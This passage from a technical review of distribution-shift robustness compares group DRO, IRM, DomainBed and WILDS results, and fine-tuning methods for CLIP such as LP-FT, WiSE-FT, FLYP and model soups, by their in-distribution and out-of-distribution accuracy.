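| CVaR DRO | Liu and colleagues | No | 96.0%, 75.9% | 0.39 | 82.5%, 64.4% | 0.76 |

Learning from Failure trains two networks together, one of them deliberately biased, and trains the other with more weight on examples where the biased network has high loss. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss.

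Every method in the table lost some average accuracy. Methods that used group labels lost only 2 to 3.5 points and gained 24 to 41 on the worst group. Methods without group labels gained less and mostly lost more. The two studies can be compared only roughly, because their ERM networks differ by nine points on the worst group of Waterbirds. Relative to Liu and colleagues' ERM network, group DRO would lose 0.20 points of average accuracy on that dataset for each point gained on the worst group, instead of 0.13.

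A single ratio for the whole worst-group gain also hides how much average accuracy is lost for the last few points. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 3.4 points higher than equal sampling on the worst group but 1.6 points lower on average, a loss of 0.47 points of average accuracy for each extra worst-group point. On CelebA, group DRO scored 5.6 points higher on the worst group with no loss in average accuracy.

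Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the rare groups will be. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the ERM network recognised about 98.6% of birds on their usual backgrounds and 73.1% on unusual ones. If 5% of the pictures have unusual backgrounds, as in training, ERM beats group DRO by almost four points. The two would be about equal if a fifth of the pictures had unusual backgrounds. If half did, ERM would score about 86% and group DRO at least 91.4%, since it scores at least that on every group.

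Much of the difficulty on Waterbirds comes from having so few pictures of waterbirds on land. More of them might reduce the loss in average accuracy, so these results don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### Group labels for choosing settings

The methods that train without group labels still need them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues chose the length of training, the penalty and the number of repetitions by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower scores are below those of an ERM network with well-chosen settings. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

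On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images, though half that number gave only 76.0%. But Sagawa and colleagues had built the Waterbirds validation set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water. A random sample of 119 images with the same mix as the training data would contain one or two waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on them.

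Group DRO can work even when the groups aren't exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label. They instead formed 64 groups using whether the person wore lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The developer still needs some idea of which attribute might mislead the network.

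No method is best for every dataset. Zhai and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat ERM, even with early stopping. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, therefore tried to predict which method would suit a given dataset. They resampled existing collections, including CelebA, to vary training set size, class balance and the strength of the misleading correlation. On each resulting dataset, they compared ERM, group DRO, two forms of balancing and a loss that enforces larger margins for small groups.

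A small network trained on these results then selected a method for new datasets from their measured properties alone. These selections led to lower worst-group error than using any one of the five methods for every dataset. Most of the experiments relied on training data with labels for the suspect attribute, and Jiang and Teney expect the predictions to hold only for shifts similar to those the small network was trained on.

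## Trials of methods that train on several domains

Reweighting can't help with a hospital that is missing from the training data. But a developer with data from several hospitals can look for features that have the same relation to the label at all of them, since that relation may also hold at the next one. Researchers call each source of data a domain. Domain generalisation means learning from several domains for use in an unseen one.

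ERM pools the examples and ignores which domain each one came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that this discards useful information. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. Only a comparison of the two training sets shows that colour's relation to the label changes between them, while shape's stays the same.

### Matching features across domains

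One family of methods trains a network to produce features with the same distribution in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested several of them. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features (a covariance measures how two features vary together). For domains $i$ and $j$ with feature means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$, it adds to the loss a penalty of the form

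$$\lambda\left(\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2\right)$$

where the second term sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) uses a second network, which learns to guess the domain from the features. The main network learns to classify the images and, at the same time, to make those guesses fail.

Matching feature distributions across domains can be harmful when a class is more common in one domain than in another. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must flag the same share of images at both, so its two error rates add up to at least 33 percentage points. Enforcing the match therefore lowers accuracy even on familiar hospitals. A variant of DANN avoids this problem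 by matching the features separately within each class.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Colored MNIST was built to test, allows the distribution of the features to change. It requires instead that a single classifier on top of the features be the best possible one in every training domain. Let $\Phi$ compute the features, let $w$ be the classifier, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in domain $e$. IRM looks for

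$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Colour fails this condition because the best classifier based on colour would have 80% confidence in one domain and 90% in the other. Shape meets it because a classifier based on shape would have 75% confidence in both.

Every constraint contains a training problem of its own, which makes the exact version very hard to solve. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

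$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the final score, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in that domain.

A model that predicts the label from colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second, so the derivatives are $+0.087$ and $-0.087$, and their squares add up to 0.015. A model that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its loss, summed over the two domains, is 1.125, compared with 0.845 for the colour model. The shape model therefore has the lower IRM objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ without seeing the test domain.

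### When IRM fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses what IRM would learn from unlimited data in $E$ domains. The data contain invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between domains. In the linear case, and under mild conditions, IRM recovers the best classifier on the invariant features if $E > d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, another solution that relies on environmental features satisfies every constraint and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it.

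An invented example shows why the number of domains matters. Suppose two environmental features, background and lighting, have noise of equal size. Their links to the label have strengths of 1 and 2 in the first domain, and 2 and 1 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both domains, so IRM can't distinguish it from an invariant feature. A third domain with strengths of 1 and 1 would show that the sum also varies, because its strength there would be 2. Photographs may contain hundreds of features that vary between domains, but the usual benchmarks have two to five training domains.

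For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on almost all the training data but behaves like ERM elsewhere. With many environmental features, its IRM penalty is so small that distinguishing it from zero would take an exponentially large number of examples. In a domain far enough from the training ones, its predictions match ERM's on nearly every input, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label. The proof shows that IRM's objective doesn't exclude such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it.

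### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. It included seven image datasets and nine methods, one of which was ERM. Two datasets are versions of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits. The others include PACS, which shows the same classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different locations.

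They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. For every combination they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains of the seven datasets for each of three ways of choosing the settings.

| Method | Settings chosen on new examples from the training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out each training domain in turn | Settings chosen on the test domain |
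|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

None of the eight special methods beat ERM by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, all of which are standard ways to raise ID accuracy. They add that the same techniques might improve the competing methods, so the result doesn't refute the earlier work.

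### Why the choice of settings decides the ranking

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% when the researchers chose settings on the training domains and 70.2% when they chose them on the test domain. ERM rose from 52.0% to 58.5% with the same change. Choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains works against IRM here. With the original training sets, a penalty strong enough to stop the model from relying on colour lowers that accuracy from 85% to 75%, so the developer would choose a weaker one.

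Choosing settings on a held-out training domain seems closer to the real problem, but it requires many domains. Colored MNIST has three, so holding out one for the test and another for choosing settings leaves only one for training. IRM then has no second domain to compare it with. IRM scored 36.3% under this procedure.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider choosing settings on the test domain a valid benchmark, because it requires labels that a developer wouldn't have. With settings chosen this way, IRM is slightly ahead of ERM in the table, but the lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

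### WILDS and the cost on familiar domains

DomainBed's main results cover only the hidden domains, so they don't show how much accuracy a method loses on familiar ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report results on both kinds of domain for several datasets in *WILDS*. They chose settings using a separate set of new domains, such as cameras that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. In the table, each pair gives the score on familiar domains, then on new ones. The wildlife scores are macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally. For the cell images, the network must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, and the new domains are other batches of the same experiment.

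| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 47.0, 31.0 | 43.5, 32.8 | 22.4, 15.1 | 37.5, 23.9 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 93.2, 70.3 | 95.4, 59.5 | 91.6, 64.2 | 93.7, 68.4 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 35.9, 29.9 | 34.0, 28.4 | 9.9, 8.2 | 28.1, 23.0 |

The expected trade-off appears only for CORAL on the wildlife camera data, where its score fell 3.5 points on familiar cameras and rose 1.8 points on new ones. Each method had three training runs, so even that loss is uncertain. In the other comparisons, the special methods did not raise scores on new domains, and on the cell images all three also lowered the score on familiar data. IRM's very low scores may have a technical cause, since Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of its penalty on the wildlife data is biased when a camera has few images.

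The tissue slides show that results on a single extra domain can mislead. At the hospital used for choosing settings, CORAL and IRM both reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ERM. At the test hospital, CORAL was 11 points behind ERM and IRM was 6 points behind. The search had also selected the weakest available penalty for both methods.

On the ten WILDS datasets, CORAL beat ERM on new data only for the wildlife cameras and CivilComments, while IRM and group DRO beat it only for CivilComments. CivilComments has a subpopulation shift, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM raised it by about ten points, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to sampling the rare group more often.

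Models can do better on these tasks when their training data includes examples from the test domain. When Koh and colleagues added one slide from the test hospital to the training data, accuracy on the hospital's other slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. For the cell images, they replaced 14 of the 33 training batches with images from the test batches, and accuracy on the test batches rose from 29.9% to 39.8%. They report that models trained on such mixtures can do well on both distributions, so the drops in accuracy don't come from an unavoidable trade-off.

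### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

These results could mean that the methods don't work. Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis supports this for IRM when there are few domains. IRM also did badly on the WILDS wildlife data, which have 243 training cameras, so it is less plausible that the methods fail only because benchmarks have too few domains. But IRM has an estimation problem on small domains, which makes the wildlife result a poor test of the underlying idea.

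The benchmarks may also lack the shifts that the methods address, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed where the domain changes the relation between image and label, and it is also where IRM has its one large success. They doubt that the other tasks are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that four or six domains are too few to compare methods on their worst domains, and that averages can mislead.

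Third, pretraining may hide differences between methods. DomainBed starts most of its networks from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which resemble some of the test domains. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, linear probing scored 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet, linear probing scored only 45.9% and full fine-tuning 77.1%. Much of the accuracy on photographs therefore seems to come from pretraining, although fine-tuning could also have damaged useful features.

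They then repeated the comparison with networks pretrained on images without labels. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains across five datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | Vision transformer, pretrained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
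| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

Fishr, which matches statistics of the training gradients across domains, no longer outperformed ERM. CORAL's lead grew with one network and almost disappeared with the other. Pretraining clearly affects the ranking, but IRM still did poorly when the pretraining changed. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and doesn't compare domains, came out ahead most consistently.

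### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

None of the newer comparisons shows that any method based on comparing domains consistently wins. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) calls CORAL the strongest method of this kind, but reports that ensembles and averages of several networks generally give the best results. In its experiments, these combine 18 trained models, so the gain requires more computing time.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats ERM on every real dataset in DomainBed, but it chose the method's settings using the test domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and introduces a standard test for models that combine several kinds of input.

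Small gains are also hard to interpret because ERM's score varies between studies. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for IRM and 85.5% for Fishr. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had obtained 85.7% with ERM, slightly more than Fishr's 85.5%. The experiments may differ in other ways, but a lead of one or two points over ERM in a single study is weak evidence that a method is better.

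With the pretrained network frozen, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports larger gains from a new method, between 2.1 and 4.2 points on average across three datasets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, where the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs were the easiest domain in PACS. Even a frozen network with ERM reached 93.2% on them, which left little room for any method to outperform the others.

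## Experiments on fine-tuning pretrained models: where the cost shows most clearly

CLIP can classify ImageNet images zero-shot, without fine-tuning on them, so researchers can measure what the same network gains and loses when it is fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) starts from OpenAI's figures for a large CLIP network, ViT-L/14. Zero-shot, the network scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% over five shifted test sets. With a last layer trained on ImageNet, it scored 85.4% on ImageNet and averaged 71.8% on the shifted sets.

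They repeated both tests and also fine-tuned all the weights.

| | Zero-shot | New last layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

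Full fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 on the shifted sets. The loss would be larger without ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet and where accuracy rose by six points. Since the network and its pretraining are the same in every column, this is a trade-off in the second sense, the cost of a setting. A developer who went back from full fine-tuning to the zero-shot network would pay two points of ImageNet accuracy for each point gained on shifted data. (ImageNet isn't strictly familiar data for a zero-shot network. In these studies, ID accuracy means accuracy on the dataset chosen for fine-tuning.)

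### Full fine-tuning against linear probing

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two usual ways of adapting a pretrained network on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy ID and 59% OOD, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. The table also includes LP-FT, which trains the last layer alone and then all the weights. Each pair of figures gives ID accuracy first, then OOD accuracy.

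| Familiar and shifted data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3, 92.3 | 91.8, 82.7 | 97.5, 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, then STL, another photo collection | 97.3, 82.4 | 91.8, 85.1 | 97.5, 90.7 |
| Living-17, new kinds of the same animals | 97.1, 77.8 | 96.5, 82.2 | 97.8, 82.6 |
| Entity-30, new kinds of the same objects | 93.6, 60.7 | 90.6, 63.2 | 93.7, 62.3 |
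| DomainNet, sketches, then photos, clipart and paintings | 84.5, 55.5 | 89.4, 79.7 | 91.6, 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America, then Africa and Europe | 56.5, 32.0 | 49.1, 36.6 | 51.8, 36.8 |
| ImageNet, then the average of four shifted sets | 81.7, 48.1 | 79.7, 58.1 | 81.7, about 60.6 |

Linear probing had higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The average slightly overstates the trade-off because it includes DomainNet, where linear probing was better on both familiar and shifted data. Without DomainNet, the average OOD advantage of linear probing falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. Kumar and colleagues suggest that DomainNet's training set, about 20,000 images, may be too small for full fine-tuning.

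### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy on shifted data with a two-layer linear network. The first layer computes pretrained features, and the second, the head, turns them into an answer. The new task needs a new head, which starts at zero or at random values, and training changes the head and the features together. The training data vary only in some directions, and gradient descent changes how the features respond only along those directions. The trained head fits the changed features, but shifted data also involve the unchanged ones, for which the head's weights are the wrong size.

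An invented example with one feature shows the size of the effect. The true function is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the network predicts $v\,(B_1x_1 + B_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, $B = (1, 1)$. In the training data, $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ is always zero.

Linear probing leaves $B$ alone and finds $v = 1$. The weights on the inputs are then $(1, 1)$, which is right everywhere.

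Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$. With squared loss and very small steps (gradient flow), the three numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1 - vB_1)\,B_1, \qquad \frac{dB_1}{dt} = 2(1 - vB_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt} = 0$$

Multiplying the first rate by $2v$ and the second by $2B_1$ gives the same result, so $v^2$ and $B_1^2$ grow equally fast and their difference stays at its starting value, $v^2 - B_1^2 = -1$. Training ends when $vB_1 = 1$. Substituting $B_1 = 1/v$ gives $v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0$, so $v = 0.786$ and $B_1 = 1.272$. The final weights on the inputs are $(1, 0.786)$, so the network is right on every training example, but its weight on $x_2$ is 21% too low.

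Stopping early would not help, because the weight on $x_2$ equals $v$, which rises from 0 to 0.786 and never gets closer to 1. Starting the head at a bad random value can be worse than starting it at zero. A head that starts at 2 ends at 1.82, which overstates the effect of $x_2$ by 82%.

There is no reason to fine-tune perfect features. But suppose pretraining had made one of two directions in the training data 20% too weak. A single head can only rescale both together, so linear probing would make errors even on familiar data, while full fine-tuning could correct each direction separately. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their linear network, full fine-tuning has lower ID error when the features are imperfect and the imperfection shows up in the training data. They also prove that as the features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that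 of full fine-tuning, at every moment of training. The proof assumes that the shifted data vary in directions absent from the training data.

Their measurements on deep networks fit the theory only partly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar features moved more, as predicted, but in the theory features along unseen directions don't move at all. The prediction about early stopping was more accurate. Even when the researchers chose the stopping time and learning rate on the shifted test data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing.

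### Fitting the head first

In the example, a developer who fits the head first starts full fine-tuning at $v = 1$. The training error is already zero, so the weights stay at $(1, 1)$. With imperfect features, some error remains and fine-tuning still changes the features, but a nearly correct head needs less correction. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids the OOD error covers only perfect features, where linear probing would have been enough.

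The evidence for LP-FT is therefore mainly experimental. On average it scored 85.7% ID, about half a point above full fine-tuning, and 68.9% OOD, about ten points above. On Living-17, it changed the features less than a tenth as much as full fine-tuning did. Training the last layer first adds almost no computing time. A trade-off remained on the satellite images, where LP-FT gained 4.8 points on other continents but lost 4.7 in North America. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that LP-FT also changes features less than full fine-tuning in language models and does better on shifted text.

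### When full fine-tuning wins

Full fine-tuning was ten points more accurate than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1, which differs very little from CIFAR-10. It was also more accurate when the pretrained features were worse. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with an older version of a network pretrained on unlabelled images. This version was ten points less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then reached 96% accuracy ID and 71% OOD, compared with 92% and 66% for linear probing.

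Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ran the same methods on a smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/16, in *Finetune like you pretrain*. The second ImageNet figure is again an average over five shifted datasets. The wildlife scores are macro F1, and the second satellite figure is accuracy on the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3, 58.7 | 8.7, 11.0 | 20.4, 18.7 |
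| Linear probing | 79.9, 57.2 | 44.5, 31.1 | 48.2, 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4, 54.8 | 48.1, 35.0 | 68.5, 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8, 60.5 | 49.7, 34.7 | 68.4, 40.4 |

The ImageNet results matched the pattern that Kumar and colleagues found. On the other two datasets, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both familiar and shifted data, and fitting the head first brought no clear OOD gain. CLIP's features suit these tasks badly, as its low zero-shot scores show, so there was less useful structure to preserve. How well the features suit the task probably also explains why linear probing did better on satellite images in the earlier study, where the network had been pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, although the two studies also split the images differently.

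*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that networks pretrained on the largest web collections can end up less robust than networks pretrained on smaller, curated ones if the fine-tuning dataset is small.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues leave fine-tuning as it is and repair the result afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot network, $\theta_0$, with the same weight of the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

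$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the large CLIP network scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, beating both of the networks that were averaged to make it on each measure. On six further shifts, including new wildlife cameras and later satellite images, the averaged network beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 to 23.2 points on shifted data and was never more than 0.3 points worse on familiar data.

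Each value of $\alpha$ gives a different network that needs no new training, so the whole range can be plotted as a curve of OOD against ID accuracy. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 (full fine-tuning), both accuracies rise at first. After ID accuracy peaks, it falls while OOD accuracy keeps rising, and after OOD accuracy peaks, both fall. A developer therefore has to choose between the two accuracies only between the peaks, and for the large CLIP network the trade-off there is small. The best ImageNet accuracy at any $\alpha$ was 87.1% and the best average on shifted data was 77.4%, and $\alpha = 0.5$ fell 0.3 points short of the first and 0.5 short of the second.

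The loss of ImageNet accuracy is larger when only the last layer differs between the two networks. In that case, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ raised accuracy on shifted data from 72.6% to 75.9% and lowered it on ImageNet from 85.2% to 83.7%, almost half a point lost for each point gained.

Adjusting ordinary settings gives a much worse trade-off. On the smaller ViT-B/16, raising the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to $3\cdot10^{-5}$ gained 5 points on ImageNet and lost 8 on shifted data. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on shifted data, since two learning rates that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet differed by as much as 8 after the shift. Of the alternatives Wortsman and colleagues tried, only another form of weight averaging, over the steps of training, matched the best results of WiSE-FT.

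WiSE-FT depends on having a good zero-shot network to average with. Goyal and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on held-out familiar data. On ImageNet, averaging then raised the OOD accuracy of full fine-tuning from 54.8% to 61.3%. It changed nothing on the wildlife photographs, and none of the older methods gained from it on the satellite images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report that the usual default of $\alpha = 0.5$ scored lower on the wildlife photographs than $\alpha = 0.8$, both ID (38.6 against 44.8) and OOD (30.8 against 33.1).

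Their table also puts plain fine-tuning above WiSE-FT at its best $\alpha$, with 47.2 and 35.6. Plain fine-tuning is WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1$, so the best $\alpha$ should score at least as high. The discrepancy probably arises because the figures for plain fine-tuning come from another team's training runs.

### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights normally produces a network that does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the zero-shot network and seems to stay in a region where error is low all along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues checked this on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. At every weight $\alpha$ on the fine-tuned network, the averaged network did better than picking the fine-tuned network with probability $\alpha$ and the zero-shot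 one otherwise. They leave open why error stays low along this line.

If the two networks differ only in their last layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores for each class, which is easier to analyse. The networks make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident than the other on the data it classifies better. Suppose that, on a sketch, the zero-shot network scores the right class 4 points above a wrong one, while the fine-tuned network scores the wrong one 1 point above the right one. The average then puts the right class 1.5 points ahead. On ImageNet photographs, the fine-tuned network is usually more confident.

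Averaging two networks can give the right answer even where both are wrong, as *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) observed with WiSE-FT. The proposed explanation is that the networks share a robust feature but rely on different spurious ones. Suppose both networks are shown a cat and give "cat" 2 points for the animal's shape, but one gives "dog" 3 points for the background and the other gives "elephant" 3 points for the skin. Each network alone is wrong, but in the average "cat" wins with 2 points, while "dog" and "elephant" get 1.5 each.

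Morelli and colleagues offer some evidence that, for full fine-tuning, averaging weights also undoes the distortion of features. They compared the outputs of image networks on a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. A fully fine-tuned CLIP network scored 0.40 against the zero-shot network. WiSE-FT, which averages the two networks' weights, scored 0.83, while averaging their outputs scored 0.67.

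### Keeping the pretraining loss

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's pretraining objective with ordinary classification. Goyal and colleagues' method, FLYP (for "finetune like you pretrain"), keeps the old objective and turns each label into a caption, as in zero-shot use. For a batch of images $I_i$ and captions $T_i$, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i))}{\sum_j \exp(f(I_i)\cdot g(T_j))}$$

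plus the same term with images and captions exchanged. Here $f$ and $g$ are the outputs of the image and text networks, scaled to length 1. The loss falls when an image's output moves towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.

On ImageNet, FLYP scored 82.6% ID and 60.2% OOD, ahead of full fine-tuning on both and level with LP-FT on OOD. Averaging its weights with the zero-shot weights raised the scores to 82.9% and 63.2%. On the wildlife photographs, FLYP without averaging scored 52.2 on familiar cameras, a clear gain of four points, and 35.6 on new cameras, where the gain is doubtful.

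Nobody fully knows why FLYP works. It trains the text network too, but doing that with an ordinary classification loss gave worse results, as did keeping FLYP's loss and freezing the text network. Goyal and colleagues also tried to remove an apparent flaw in the loss. If a batch contains two images of dogs, the loss pushes each away from the other's caption, although both captions are correct. Removing those terms lowered accuracy on tissue slides by 1.3 points. They conclude that matching the pretraining procedure exactly is what matters, but this describes the results more than it explains them.

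### Model soups

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) average the weights of several versions of a model fine-tuned with different settings, instead of keeping only the version with the best accuracy on held-out familiar data. A uniform soup includes all the versions. To make a greedy soup, they start with the best version, try adding the others in order of accuracy, and keep each one only if the averaged model's accuracy on the held-out data doesn't drop.

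They tested this on 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP network.

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second best | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup (5 versions) | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Averaging the outputs of all versions | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy soup beat the best single version by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on shifted data, so the gain on shifted data did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. There was a small trade-off between the two soups, as the uniform soup was 0.7 points better than the greedy soup on shifted data but 1.1 points worse on ImageNet. Averaging the networks' outputs did about as well as the greedy soup, but it requires running all 72 networks on every image, whereas a soup is a single network.

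A much larger network already scored 90.7% on ImageNet, and the greedy soup raised that by 0.2 points and its accuracy on shifted data by 0.6. Versions trained with high learning rates can end up too far apart to average, which lowers the accuracy of a uniform soup, but the greedy soup leaves them out. The ImageNet gains were smaller for a network pretrained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet photographs than for CLIP. On four text tasks, the gains ranged from zero to 1.4 points.

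### Newer methods and shifting baselines

Most later methods try to limit how much the features change during fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues' SAE-FT uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks CLIP's output for an image into a few active features from a large dictionary. Its penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from activating features that the zero-shot model did not use for that image, but lets it strengthen or weaken those the zero-shot model did use. They compared SAE-FT with a much simpler penalty on the squared change in the output, and with published results for ViT-B/16.

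| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on the squared change in output | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

StarFT adds to FLYP a set of captions that mention spurious features, and keeps the network's outputs for those captions close to the zero-shot ones. The last four methods are within 0.2 points of one another on shifted data, so the dictionary of features adds almost nothing on ImageNet. SAE-FT is more accurate than the zero-shot and the fully fine-tuned network on ImageNet and on each of the four shifted sets. The loss of accuracy on shifted data from plain fine-tuning is therefore avoidable on these benchmarks.

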